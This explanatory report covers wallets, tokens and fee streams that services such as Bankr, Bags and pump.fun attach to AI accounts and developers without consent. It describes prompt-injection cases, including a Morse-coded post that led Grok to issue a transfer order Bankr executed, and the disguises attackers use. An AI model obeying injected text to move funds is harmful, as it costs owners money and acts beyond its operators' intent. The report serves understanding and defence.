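# Wallets, tokens and identities attached to AI systems without their operators' consent

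## AI accounts, crypto wallets and the parties involved

Grok is an AI chatbot with its own account on the social network X. From March 2025 the account also had a cryptocurrency wallet, which an outside trading service, Bankr, had created without a request from Grok's maker. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that in May 2026 a stranger got Grok to post a reply that Bankr's software carried out as a payment order, sending tokens then worth about $174,000 out of the wallet. Outside services have also attached trading fees, directory listings and software integrations to the names of AI systems without a request from the companies that run them.

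### A chatbot that answers in public

Most AI assistants on social media talk to one person at a time, as Meta AI does in private chats on Instagram. Grok has a public account on X. Anyone can write "@grok" in a post, and the chatbot's answer appears in the same thread, under its own name, where other people and programs can read it. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) dates Grok's arrival in X's threads to 7 March 2025. The paper also mentions AskPerplexity, an automated account that belongs to the AI search company Perplexity.

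In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues counted more than 7.1 million posts calling on Grok in the last seven days of August 2025, a few weeks after its maker had opened the feature to every user of X. Over the three months they studied, Grok answered about 62% of such requests, and half of its answers had 20 views or fewer after 48 hours. But a program that scans X for commands picks up a post regardless of its view count, so an obscure reply can still set off a payment.

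People outside the company have considerable influence over what Grok posts, most directly by making requests. Bobek and colleagues list "Explain this post" and "Translate what is said in the video" among the typical ones. When Grok translates a text, its original author has in effect written most of the reply. Requests to explain, summarize or translate made up only 4.4% of the 169,137 exchanges in their sample, but at the volumes Mei and colleagues measured, that is still a lot of posts. About 80% of all requests were replies in existing threads, so the text Grok has to process often comes from a third person, who may not have addressed Grok at all.

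According to X's help page, Grok can also decide whether to search public posts and the web before answering. Someone who has never tagged Grok may therefore still affect what it writes.

Grok's maker has acknowledged both kinds of influence. In July 2025, Grok posted a run of antisemitic messages. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported that the team blamed an update containing outdated code, which it said had left Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts". Elon Musk, the company's founder, said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please, according to PolitiFact. The company had some reason to blame its users, so neither explanation settles what went wrong. But they show that the company knew, ten months before the wallet lost its tokens, that strangers could steer the account.

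### The companies and people involved

The **model provider** is the company that develops the AI model. Grok's provider is the firm Musk founded as xAI in 2023. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI in July. On 4 October Musk posted that the unit would become SpaceXSI, as Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) reported. The 27 October version of SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) confirms the change, giving the legal name as SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC. Bankr created the wallet, and the attacker emptied it, while the business was still called xAI, and press reports of the loss use that name.

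The **account operator** runs the public account through which the AI posts. For Grok on X, the operator and the model provider are the same company, xAI. In July 2025, xAI used Grok's own account to respond to concerns about the chatbot's output: "We are aware of recent posts made by Grok" (Bloomberg Government, *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts*, 2025). The account therefore carries millions of automatic replies to strangers and occasional statements from staff, all under one name. A service that checks only which account a message came from cannot distinguish a company decision from a chatbot's answer to a puzzle.

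Elsewhere, different companies often hold the two roles. SpaceXSI also sells developers and businesses access to its models under separate enterprise terms. If a developer uses that access to run a chatbot on their own X account, the developer is the account operator and SpaceXSI is only the model provider. The developer might accept a wallet for the account, and SpaceXSI might never know.

X, the network that hosts the account, is also involved. It has belonged to the same corporate group as xAI since March 2025, although xAI's *Consumer FAQs* (2025), dated that May, still described X Corp. as a separate company. SpaceXSI's terms still exclude Grok on X, which people use under X's terms. The same FAQ page includes a note that xAI "does not sell or issue tokens, coins, or crypto". xAI gave no reason for the note, but companies don't usually post one like it unless people have been asking.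 The note doesn't cover the company's view of tokens that other people had sent to its chatbot.

A **binding platform** is an outside service that links an AI account's name to an asset, an identity or a power to act. Grok's was Bankr, which lets people trade crypto by writing ordinary sentences, including in posts on X. After the loss, Bankr's team said that every X account that interacts with the service automatically gets a wallet, and that nobody at xAI administered Grok's wallet. Bankr had an interest in saying this because it places control of the wallet with whoever runs the Grok account.

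A **user** is anyone who writes to the AI account or gives the binding platform an instruction, and nearly all users want something harmless. An **attacker** writes to the same account to make the system do something its operator did not intend. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* stresses that the attacker in May 2026 needed no stolen password and never touched the wallet's keys. The attacker only had to post on X, which any user can do. People who had bought the token in Grok's wallet also had a stake, and some of them joined the argument over getting the money back.

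### Transfers, keys and wallets

A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers keep jointly, each with its own copy. A transfer is a new entry in the ledger, recording for instance that 3 billion tokens have moved from Grok's address to another. An address is a long string of characters that works like an account number. The ledger in this case belongs to a network named Base.

A blockchain transfer is hard to reverse because no bank can cancel it. If a thief uses a stolen credit card, the card company can refund the owner and pursue the shop. On a blockchain, the tokens come back only if whoever now controls them sends them back. CryptoSlate notes that recovery depends on the other party, public pressure or the police. According to Bankr, the person who took the funds from Grok's wallet returned about 80% of them.

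A **private key**, which is a very large secret number, authorizes transfers. Software uses the key to produce a digital signature, and the network accepts a transfer only if the signature matches the address. It doesn't check who signed, so anyone who copies the key can spend the money. The owner can't change the key like a password, and the only remedy is to move everything to a new address before the thief takes it.

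A **wallet** is the software or device that keeps the key and signs with it. The tokens exist only as entries in the ledger, not in the wallet, so someone whose phone is destroyed with a wallet app on it loses no tokens if they have a copy of the key elsewhere.

Base's documentation warns developers against having an AI agent (a program that uses a model to carry out tasks) generate its own wallet key. The key would then be in the text of the agent's conversation, where other software might log it and anyone with access to the history could extract it. Base instead recommends a **server-held wallet**, in which a separate service stores the key on its own machines. The agent sends the service a request, such as "pay this address five dollars", and the service signs the transaction without showing the agent the key.

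An agent that doesn't hold a wallet's key can't be tricked into revealing it, but someone may still trick the agent into making a request, and the service that holds the key will sign that request if it trusts the agent. A party that has never held the key can therefore have **spend authority**, the power to make a wallet send its contents.

It is not entirely clear who held the key to Grok's wallet. According to Base's documentation, Bankr stores and manages the keys of its customers' agents, but Bankr's team said of Grok's wallet that Bankr "doesn't custody it or hold keys". The two statements may concern different products, or an outside supplier may have kept the keys, since Bankr has used one, Privy, to assign wallets through social media logins. In either case, Bankr's software got the transfer signed, and BeInCrypto reports that Bankr both signed and sent it.

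### Tokens, launchpads and fees

A **token** is a unit that a blockchain keeps count of. Some tokens represent dollars, but many are worth only what buyers will pay, and anyone can create one in minutes. The token that left Grok's wallet was DRB, short for DebtReliefBot. At $174,000 for 3 billion, each DRB was worth about six thousandths of a cent. CryptoSlate values the same transfer at $155,000 to $200,000, and a summary marked as AI-generated in OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts it at $150,000 to $200,000. Valuations of holdings like this are always approximate, because the price of a small token moves quickly and a large sale can push it down.

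Unlike DRB tokens, which are interchangeable, each **NFT** (non-fungible token) has its own identity, which makes it suitable as a ticket or membership card. A wallet that holds Bankr's Club Membership NFT can do more on Bankr. Someone gave one to Grok's wallet shortly before the loss.

People can send tokens to an ordinary address without its owner's consent because the address has no way to decline a transfer. Marketers use this for an **airdrop**, a free distribution of tokens to many addresses, usually to draw attention to a new project. Criminals use it too. In 2025 the FBI warned that fraudsters were sending tokens to wallets on the Hedera network with a memo linking to a page that asked for the owner's wallet login.

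A **token launchpad** is a service that creates a token and opens a market for it at a customer's request. CryptoSlate describes Bankr as one. The request can be a sentence giving the token's name, which software then carries out. Launchpads earn money from **trading fees**, a small percentage of every purchase and sale, and may share the fees with the customer or someone the customer chooses. If the fee is 1% and people trade $1 million of a new token in a week, the fees come to $10,000. If the settings direct half of that to a celebrity's account, the celebrity is owed $5,000, even if they have never heard of the token.

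### API keys and prompt injection

Programs use online services through an API, a set of commands that one piece of software can send to another. An **API key** is the password a program sends with those commands. A trading bot, for example, sends its key to a crypto exchange along with an order to buy, and the exchange charges the order to the key's owner. Unlike a private key, an API key can be cancelled by the service that issued it. The service can also restrict the key so that a bot can look up prices but not place orders.

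Restrictions of this kind matter because a bot with a valid key can still act on bad instructions. CryptoSlate describes a trading bot that reads market commentary, emails and web pages. If one of those pages contains the sentence "sell everything now" and the bot treats it as an order, the exchange executes the sale because the key is valid.

Security researchers call this **prompt injection**, in which text written by an outsider gets an AI system to do something its operator or user did not intend. It works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it has to process as one stream of text. If an assistant is asked to summarize an email that contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, nothing in the form of the text marks that instruction as content to summarize rather than a command to follow. Developers train models to ignore such instructions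 and add filters to catch them, but some still get through. Attackers also disguise the instructions, and BeInCrypto lists Morse code, base64 text encoding and game-like framing among the common disguises. The message that reached Grok in May 2026 was reportedly in Morse code. Grok translated it into plain English and posted the result with Bankr's bot tagged.

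## What counts as attaching something to an AI without consent

An outside platform creates an **unrequested binding** when it links an AI account's public name to an asset, a power to act or an identity without a request from the account's operator. The wallet that Bankr created for Grok is an example.

### The conditions

An attachment has to meet three conditions:

1. An outside platform links the account's public name to a resource.
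2. The account operator did not ask for the link.
3. The account's outputs can move the resource, or outsiders credit the resource to the account.

A token isn't attached to an AI just because its name resembles that of the AI or its maker. When Musk announced Grok in November 2023, a token called XAI rose 175% before falling back, Fortune (2023) reported. Its name resembled that of Grok's maker, but Grok's account received nothing as a result. If a launchpad had directed part of the token's trading fees to @grok, that would have counted as attaching the token to the account.

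Only the operator's request counts as consent. Fans and the platform that supplies the wallet may want Grok to have one, but neither is accountable to the public for what the account does.

A link between a wallet and an AI's social media account matters if the account's posts can trigger transactions. Simulacrum, a service that the crypto firm Empyreal launched in late 2024, makes this possible for any social media profile. FSInsight's *Empyreal* (2024) calls this a "social wallet". According to Simulacrum's documentation, observers first confirm that a profile posted certain words at a certain time, and software then carries out those words as a blockchain transaction. At launch, two of three AI validators had to agree on what the post said. People can therefore make transactions without setting up a wallet, but a chatbot that answers strangers may trigger one with any reply worded like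 a command.

A link also matters if people believe it exists. The Ethereum guide *AI agents* says that aixbt, an automated X account that comments on crypto markets, controls its own wallet. Readers who believe this will treat the wallet's trades as aixbt's, regardless of who holds the key.

### Assets, powers to act and identities

Assets, such as a token balance or a stream of trading fees, are the easiest resource to recognize. A power to act is the ability to make something happen by posting, such as sending funds or launching a token. Grok's membership NFT counts as a power to act because it mattered almost entirely for what it unlocked on Bankr, rather than as property. An identity marks an address, a listing or a piece of software as the AI's, so that other people or programs can recognize it. For example, Simulacrum lets a profile register a readable name for an address on the Base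 network.

Grok's wallet combined all of these, since it held tokens, people could control it through posts, and it was known as Grok's. Distinguishing them helps when somebody tries to undo a binding. If the tokens are given away, incoming fees will fill the wallet again. Switching off commands from posts protects the balance, but the public will still believe Grok owns it.

### Impersonation, takeover and other neighbors

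An impersonator sets up an account or token and passes it off as Grok's without involving the real account. Because a binding uses the real account, the usual advice for spotting an impostor, to check the handle, doesn't protect against it.

In an account takeover, an attacker obtains the login and posts as the account. Creating a binding doesn't require the login, and neither did exploiting Grok's. But a binding makes a takeover more expensive. FSInsight warned that anyone who got into a social media profile could reach the funds attached to it, so an operator who never wanted a wallet may face a theft rather than just embarrassing posts.

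Prompt injection can also happen without a binding. If a stranger gets a chatbot to post "send 3 billion tokens" and no program acts on its posts, no tokens move.

Some people connect their own wallets to an AI assistant. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes crypto wallets with built-in agents that users can instruct to trade. This can go badly wrong, but the owner of the money chose the arrangement, and nobody presents the money as belonging to the assistant.

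### Degrees of consent

An operator can stand in one of five positions toward a binding:

- Requested: the operator asked for the link before it existed.
- Accepted later: the operator found out about the link and then took control of the resource or began to use it.
- Tolerated: the operator knows and does nothing.
- Unknown: outsiders can't tell whether the operator knows, or what it wants.
- Refused: the operator has said that it doesn't want the link.

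A link falls outside the definition only if the operator requested it beforehand. If an operator accepts a wallet six months after a platform created it, the platform still exposed the operator to six months of risk without asking. Accepting the wallet does change who is responsible from then on.

An operator's request can also cover less than a platform would like. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records each approval along with the exact action it covers. In that system, permission to send one email to Alice doesn't extend to a changed message or another recipient. By that standard, an operator who asks for a wallet to receive tips has not asked for one that sends money whenever a post contains an instruction to do so.

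Refusals also vary in scope. Some software developers have turned down specific token fees that strangers assigned to them. Musk made a more general statement in 2023, which Fortune also reported, that his companies would never create a cryptocurrency. That statement doesn't address whether Grok's account may receive tokens that other people create.

### Whether silence is consent

An operator's silence can arguably be read as agreement. The Block's *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* (2025) reported that anyone with an account's X login can manage its wallet through Bankr's website. After the loss in May 2026, Bankr's developer also pointed to a setting that stops Bankr from acting on an account's replies, according to CryptoSlate. An operator who knows about both options and leaves the setting alone has at least had a chance to object.

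An operator cannot object to a wallet it doesn't know about. Privy's *From Terminal to Timeline* (2025), a post by the company whose technology Bankr used, advertises Bankr's automatic wallets and praises them for being invisible. Even after discovering the wallet, the operator must log in to a service it never joined to object, and logging in may look like claiming the money. It would have to do this again for every other platform that creates such wallets, and it has no control over how many there are.

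Platforms can instead require the recipient to accept a transfer. ForumPay's *Crypto payments meet social media platform X as it introduces bitcoin tipping* describes BitBit, a service that sends bitcoin to a username on X and gives the recipient 21 days to create a wallet and accept it. If the recipient does nothing, BitBit treats that as a refusal and returns the money to the sender, so some tips fail.

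An operator's silence therefore amounts to toleration at most, and only if the operator knew. Grok's operator probably knew about the wallet from mid-March 2025, when The Block put its accumulated fees at over half a million dollars. But probably learning of the wallet afterward doesn't count as having requested it.

### Whether a model's output can be its operator's request

A defender of the wallet could argue that xAI asked for it through Grok, but accounts of Grok's first contact with Bankr disagree about how much the chatbot did. Privy wrote that Grok, when asked about tokens on Base, "triggered BankrBot to provision a wallet for itself". OECD's *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions*, an incident monitor entry whose summary is marked as AI-generated, says Grok exploited a loophole to create the wallet. The Block reported that a user asked Grok to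 suggest a token name, Grok suggested one, and Bankr's software issued the token. Bankr's software had generated the wallet automatically.

The Block's version fits the surviving text best. ForkLog reproduces Grok's reply of 7 March 2025, which begins "For BankrBot deployment, suggest 'DebtReliefBot' as the name". It then proposes the ticker DRB and explains why both are good choices. The reply answers the user's question and doesn't mention a wallet. The OECD summary places the wallet on Solana, but the tokens were on Base, a different blockchain. One of the articles behind the summary was headlined "Grok Breaks Free". Privy was promoting its own product, though "triggered" is accurate in the narrow sense that the reply set off Bankr's software, which doesn't require intent.

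The reply could not have launched the token without outside help. At the time, Bankr required an account to hold 5 million Bankr tokens before it could create a new token. Grok's wallet didn't have enough, and The Block reports that someone from Bankr's community sent it the tokens it needed.

So this output was not a request. It's harder to say what would follow if Grok had written "Bankr, please open a wallet for me". *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025), a paper on contract law, would probably treat xAI as bound by those words. It argues that bots cannot consent and are therefore tools of whoever deploys them, and that their activity would bind the deployer even if the law recognized them as agents. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) discusses "apparent authority", the doctrine that a principal (the party an agent acts for) can be responsible for acts that a reasonable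 outsider believes the agent is authorized to perform, even if the principal never explicitly authorized them. It also notes that what an airline's chatbot says is part of the information the airline offers the public.

These arguments apply poorly to Grok. The tool argument assumes that bots do only what their deployers program them to do, but strangers supply much of what Grok posts. The airline's chatbot was there to tell customers about the airline, while xAI presented Grok as a chatbot that answers posts, without suggesting that it could open financial accounts. That matters because, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains, an appearance of authority must come from the principal's own words or conduct, and the outsider must reasonably rely on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which draws on Indian law, predicts that courts will bind a deployer that configured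 an agent, gave it credentials and presented it as acting on the deployer's behalf. xAI configured Grok, but Grok received the wallet without xAI giving it any credentials for Bankr.

The Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025), from the United Nations commission on trade law, takes a similar approach. Article 7 attributes a system's action to the person who "uses the system for that purpose". This holds even if the outcome was unexpected, so a company that runs a purchasing bot could not disown a purchase merely because it was surprised by it. But xAI did not use Grok for the purpose of acquiring wallets. Article 8, included for states that want a rule on unexpected actions, prevents the other party from relying on an action if it knew or should have known that the operator could not reasonably have expected that action. The Model Law covers only contracts and has no force until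 a state enacts it. Still, its test is sensible, and Bankr would struggle to meet it. Within a week of the first token, Bankr's founder told The Block that "Grok was not built to responsibly manage its own wallet".

An AI system's output can count as its operator's request if the operator set the system up to make requests of that kind. For example, a trading bot's order to buy is its operator's order. A chatbot's suggestion of a token name is not a request for a wallet, and a sentence that a stranger dictated to the chatbot would not count as the operator's request either.

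One exception is a project described in Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free*, in which developers deliberately handed an X account over to an AI. If no human can operate the account any longer, only the model can make a request. But Nous Research presents this as a departure from ordinary agents, whose human developers can still control the memory, the accounts and the model. Grok is an ordinary case in that respect, because anyone could have asked the company that runs it for consent.

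### aixbt, Lobstar Wilde and Truth Terminal

Three other AI accounts with well-known wallets give mixed results:

| Account | Who set up the wallet | Who supplied the contents | Link by an outside platform | Operator did not ask | Outputs move it, or outsiders credit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aixbt | Probably Simulacrum | Another bot, then token traders through fees | Probably | Probably | Both |
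| Lobstar Wilde | Its operator | The operator, then strangers | For the fees only | True of the fees and gifts, false of the wallet | Both |
| Truth Terminal | Its operator controls it | An investor, then strangers | No | True of most gifts | Outsiders credit it |

aixbt comes closest to Grok. Simmi, a bot that Empyreal ran to show off Simulacrum, tipped aixbt $1,000 through the service, and users then prompted aixbt into launching a token called CHAOS. By mid-December 2024, according to FSInsight, CHAOS and Simmi's own token had together earned more than $600,000 in fees, half of it for Empyreal. FSInsight was recommending Empyreal's token to its clients, so its enthusiasm deserves a discount, but its account of how the wallet came about includes no request from aixbt's operator.

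On 18 March 2025, aixbt lost about 55 ETH, then worth about $100,000. It is unclear whether the money was in the Simulacrum wallet. The account posted that the "simu wallet was cooked", and The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) took "simu" to mean a simulation wallet for building model portfolios. "Simu" could just as well be short for Simulacrum, and a simulation doesn't need $100,000 of real currency. If the wallet was Simulacrum's, it meets all three conditions, and the operator had probably accepted it by then, since the team responded to the theft by moving keys and servers. If The Block is right, the team was using its own wallet and the loss didn't involve a binding.

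The cause of the loss is unclear too. The maintainer blamed an intruder in the bot's dashboard and denied that anyone had manipulated the agent, but The Block also describes two malicious replies that prompted the transfer. An intruder could have used the dashboard to feed those replies to the agent, which would make the loss partly a takeover.

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built the trading bot Lobstar Wilde in February 2026, gave it a wallet with $50,000 worth of Solana's currency, and told it to make a million. Because Pash provided the wallet himself, it was not an unrequested binding. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* recounts that strangers soon created a token named LOBSTAR and assigned 5% of the supply to the bot's wallet, which also began receiving the token's trading fees. The fee stream meets all three conditions for an unrequested binding, but the 5% was an airdrop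 because it was a gift to an address that Pash had set up.

That gift made up most of the loss. A stranger asked the bot for 4 SOL, saying his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster. The bot tried to send about $300 worth of LOBSTAR but sent its entire holding, which SolanaFloor values at $441,000 and Marino and Juels at $450,000. The recipient sold the tokens for only about $40,000. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) attributes the error to a misreading of the request, but Pash's technical explanation is more convincing. A crash had erased the bot's conversation history, including the record that it already held some 52 million tokens from strangers. After a small purchase, the bot checked its balance, treated the whole amount as the new purchase and sent it all. Without the gift, the same bug would have cost a few hundred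 dollars. Pash knew about the tokens, and the wallet kept collecting fees after the mistake, so he at least tolerated the arrangement.

Truth Terminal, the developer Andy Ayrey's chatbot account, fails the first condition. Ayrey said that he controlled its wallet and planned to transfer it to a legal entity, according to The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*, although the crypto data firm Arkham (2024) captions a picture of one exchange as the bot creating a wallet and replying with the address. In July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin to an address the bot had posted, as Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* reports. That October, traders hoping to use the bot's influence sent it GOAT and other joke tokens, and its holdings passed $500,000, according to CryptoSlate's *Autonomous AI agent earns $500,000 in crypto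 after spurring memecoin movement*. The public credited these holdings to the bot, but no platform had created the link. Unlike xAI in the Bankr case, Ayrey had a wallet that he knew about and could secure.

Some senders did think the bot had asked for tokens. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* quotes a log, addressed to the AI model Claude, in which the speaker wants half of a token's supply "to be held by me, Tim". Readers found the log, somebody launched a token called SCOOP, and the "requested" share went to Truth Terminal's wallet, where it was worth over $7 million at one point. A stray log is weak evidence of what Ayrey wanted. The account's posts are better evidence, because Ayrey approved them before they went out, according to Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel*. On 23 October 2024, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, publicly offered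 to set up a wallet for the bot, according to IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal*. He addressed the offer to the bot, but an acceptance posted by the account would also have been Ayrey's.

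## How wallets and fees are tied to a name without asking

X and GitHub let outside software look up any account by its handle. A platform that wants to attach a wallet or fees to an account therefore needs only the handle, a database and new blockchain addresses. Logging in to the account is necessary only for taking control of the wallet or the collected fees.

### From a mention to a wallet

A **name-keyed wallet** is a wallet that a service creates for a social media account, to be controlled by whoever controls that account. Privy's *Bankr Twitter bot guide* contains sample code for a bot similar to Bankr, which shows how few steps the method takes. Bankr's own code is separate and may include checks that the sample lacks.

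The sample bot checks X every ten seconds for new posts that mention it. X returns the text of each post, the numeric ID of its author and the accounts the author tagged. If the author is a chatbot, its operator sees only another automatic reply on the chatbot's account at this stage.

The bot then searches its database for a wallet that matches the author's ID. If it finds none, it requests a new wallet from Privy's service and saves the ID and the wallet together. Only that database entry links the wallet to the account. The blockchain shows an address with no name, and nothing changes on X. Because the code uses the numeric ID, which stays the same when an account changes its handle, renaming the account would not remove the wallet. The sample includes no message telling the account holder that the wallet exists.

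A person can get a wallet without ever writing to the bot. When a user asks the sample bot to pay another user, the code looks up both accounts and creates a wallet for either one that lacks it. An example post in Privy's guide asks the bot to send 1 ETH to @elonmusk. If Musk had no wallet, the code would create one without notifying him. Bankr itself required an account to interact with its bot first, for example by mentioning it, according to The Block. This gives a chatbot little protection, because a stranger only has to ask it a question that leads it to mention Bankr's bot.

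From then on, the account's posts work as commands. The sample bot passes each post to a language model, which turns it into a specific action, such as paying a certain user 0.01 ETH. The bot then finds the wallet of the post's author and pays from it. It requires no confirmation from the author and sets no limit on the amount. A person who types "send 0.01 ETH" has at least decided to send it, but X lists a chatbot's account as the author of its replies even when someone else supplied the words.

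The operator may hear about some commands afterward. In Privy's example of a token launch, the bot privately messages the new token's address to the author. In the payment example, neither side gets such a message, so an operator would have to watch the blockchain or happen to see the chatbot's post to learn that money had left the wallet.

In a **claim**, a named person or account operator takes control of something a platform has reserved for them. On Bankr, they do this by logging in to its website through X. According to Bankless' *Getting Started with Bankr Terminal*, the user approves the account's connection to Bankr, sets a recovery email and deposits funds. The approval screen is the first request for the account holder's permission in the documented process, and the wallet may already have held money for months by then.

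The documents don't establish how much control a claim gives the operator. Privy's guide for Telegram bots describes wallets that belong to the user from the start, with a second signing key for the bot. A user who logs in can export the private key and can eventually revoke the bot's permission. Exporting the key alone would not stop the bot's own key from working. The guide for X bots has no claim step, and its code creates the wallet without naming an owner. Neither guide shows which design Bankr used for wallets like Grok's.

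Claiming a wallet by logging in to X works for a person who runs their own account. At a company, a junior employee or an outside agency may hold the login without authority to accept property on the company's behalf. Bankless recommends a recovery email as a backup for users who lose access to X. Unless Bankr has some further check, an intruder who briefly got the login could set that email and still get into the wallet after the operator had recovered the X account.

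### Gifts and token gates

A token is usually a program that keeps a table of addresses and balances. When someone sends 100 tokens, the program subtracts 100 from the sender's row and adds 100 to the recipient's. The recipient doesn't sign anything and may not be online.

An ordinary address can't reject the tokens because it is only an entry in that table, with no software to run a check. Developers can instead put a program at an address, and some NFT standards check that the program can handle an incoming NFT before the transfer goes through. The owner of an ordinary wallet can hide an unwanted token or send it somewhere else, but sending it requires control of the wallet, which an operator who has never claimed the wallet doesn't have.

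Most unwanted tokens are clutter, but they matter more when a service uses a **token gate**, a rule that gives extra powers to any wallet holding a certain token or NFT. The gate's software checks whether the wallet's balance on the blockchain meets a minimum. The balance doesn't show whether the holder bought the tokens or a stranger sent them. This is how gifts could give Grok's wallet more powers on Bankr.

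Token gates work well enough when the person who wants the powers also pays for them, since buying a membership is a fairly clear request for it. With a gift, one person pays and another person's account gets the powers. In most computer systems, only an administrator can change what an account may do. A token gate that counts gifted tokens lets any outsider with enough money make that change, and an outsider who expects to influence what the wallet does afterward may get the money back.

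A platform could avoid this by requiring the account holder to log in and turn on the new powers, though this would add a step for paying members. Bankr instead removed its first restriction, a minimum holding for launching a token, by mid-March 2025, The Block reported. Every account could then launch tokens without a stranger's gift.

### Fee assignment on Clanker, Bags and pump.fun

A **fee assignment** is a setting that lets a token's creator direct part of the trading fees to a named person or account. Launchpads differ in how they identify the recipient and in whether a recipient who does nothing still receives the money.

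Clanker, the launch software that Bankr used on the Base network, pays fees to blockchain addresses, so another service has to connect each address to a name. In Privy's sample code, the bot gives Clanker the wallet address of the post's author. If a chatbot's reply triggers the launch, that is the wallet the bot created for the chatbot. At launch, the creator sets the recipients and their shares. The shares can't be changed afterwards, but an administrator for each recipient's position can change the receiving address.

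A program called the fee locker holds the fees, and anyone can trigger their transfer to the recipient. Clanker chose this design because many users direct their fees to shared wallets or other programs that can't make the request themselves. Clanker's *FAQ* tells creators that their unclaimed balance may be lower than expected because someone else has already triggered a payout to them. An operator therefore can't refuse the money simply by leaving it unclaimed. The locker also combines fees from all of a recipient's tokens that trade against the same currency, so an operator that wanted to return the fees from one token would have to work out that token's share from past transactions.

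The service that creates the link can also profit from it. Under the older arrangement in Clanker's *LpLockerv2*, Clanker took 20% of the fees and split the remaining 80% between the token's creator and the "interface", the app the creator used to launch the token.

DL News' *Pump.fun rival Bags hits $1bn in trading volumes* reported that Bags, a launchpad on the Solana blockchain, required the creator of every token to name someone to receive royalties, usually the artist or internet personality behind the idea. Pump.fun, a larger Solana launchpad, had no such rule at the time.

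Bags' *Launch Token with Shared Fees* describes the process for developers. The creator enters a username on X, TikTok, GitHub or the streaming site Kick. Bags' software looks up the Solana wallet it has matched to that username, and the script writes the wallet into the token's fee settings. By default, 90% of the shared fees go to the named person and 10% to the creator. The sample script uses the username "elonmusk", and Privy also uses Musk, the head of Grok's maker, in its example of how to pay someone. The form doesn't distinguish people from chatbots, so "grok" would also work if Bags had a wallet for it.

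The process has no step for asking or telling the named person. According to the troubleshooting advice, a launch can fail because the user "may not have a registered fee share wallet", which might mean that some people have to sign up first. But Goedecke writes in *Crypto grifters are recruiting open-source AI developers* that the person behind an X account can become a Bags recipient without agreeing to it or even knowing about it, and the cases of January 2026 support this.

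Bags has since raised the limit to 100 fee recipients per token. AI agents can also use the system. ClawHub, a directory of add-ons for AI agents, lists one with instructions for looking up another agent's fee wallet by its username on Moltbook, a social network for agents, and assigning that wallet half of a token's fees. ClawHub has flagged the add-on for review. An agent using it could assign fees to another agent without a person on either side making the decision.

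Bags also works on Robinhood Chain, a blockchain from the brokerage Robinhood. According to Bags' *Claim Creator Fees*, fees there build up in the token's program until the recipient claims them. Unlike on Clanker, a recipient who does nothing never receives the money, but the token can keep trading with the recipient's name attached.

Pump.fun extended the practice to GitHub, where programmers store and share code. It announced the feature on 13 February 2026, according to PANews' *Pump.fun launches GitHub creator fee sharing feature* (2026). Token creators can use the mobile app to direct their fees to any GitHub account. In *Pump.fun launches on GitHub with creator fee sharing* (2026), 137Labs notes that this can reward people who write useful code but don't belong to any token project. 137Labs also sees the feature as a bid for new users and a better story, and doubts it will do anything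 about the flood of short-lived tokens.

GitFundMe, a team that launches tokens on behalf of popular GitHub projects, says "you don't need permission from the account owner." The owner collects fees by logging in with GitHub, and unclaimed fees never expire. GitFundMe presents this as funding for developers, but the earnings it advertises are its own, a reported 5,588 SOL (about $446,000) from more than 160 tokens. Two tokens whose names have no obvious connection to software account for 4,980 SOL of that.

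The GitHub user doesn't have to set anything up on the blockchain either. Pump.fun's *Pump SDK* instructs developers to create a special fee account for a GitHub recipient before adding that person to the list, so the launching app does both steps.

A later change makes the assignments hard to undo. Under the rules in Pump.fun's *Creator Rewards Sharing*, a creator can set the fee distribution only once. This stops a creator from advertising a famous recipient and then quietly redirecting the money, but it also means the creator can't remove a developer who objects to being listed.

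### What $238,000 in fees represents

When Goedecke wrote about the software engineer Steve Yegge, a token that a stranger had launched on Bags had earned Yegge $238,000. If the fee is 1% of every trade and all of it goes to the named person, the trades totaled $23.8 million. Crypto Valley Journal's *Ralph and Gas Town* (2026) reports that Bags' arrangement passed on 99% of the fees, which raises the total to about $24 million.

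Supporters did not necessarily put $23.8 million into Yegge's project, because traders can sell the same tokens to each other many times. If they trade $1,000 worth of tokens 50 times, they produce $50,000 of trades and $500 in fees. The fees measure trading activity, which is a poor guide to how many traders cared about the software. *Funding Open Source?* (2026), on DSHR's Blog, estimates that buyers lost about $3 million in total, with roughly 90% going to the people behind the token and 10% to Yegge. The post doesn't show how it reached those figures, so they are only a rough indication.

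The same trades would generate different payments on other platforms. Under the rules in Bags' *Customize Token Fees*, if a new token has a 2% fee and none of it is reinvested in the token's market, Bags gets 1% of each trade, whoever launched the token gets 0.25% and the named recipients get 0.75%. On $23.8 million of trades, the recipients would get $178,500 and the launcher $59,500. On pump.fun, the creator's fee falls from 0.95% for tokens with a total value below $300,000 to 0.05% for those above $20 million, according to Blockworks' *Pump.fun adopts dynamic fee model as market share surges past Bonk*. The creator would get $226,100 on the same trades at the highest rate and $11,900 at the lowest.

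In January 2026, someone who launched a token on Bags and gave nearly all of its fees to a stranger had to profit mainly by holding the token and selling it at a higher price. Under Bags' newer rules, the launcher also earns 0.25% on every trade.

### Developers named by strangers in January 2026

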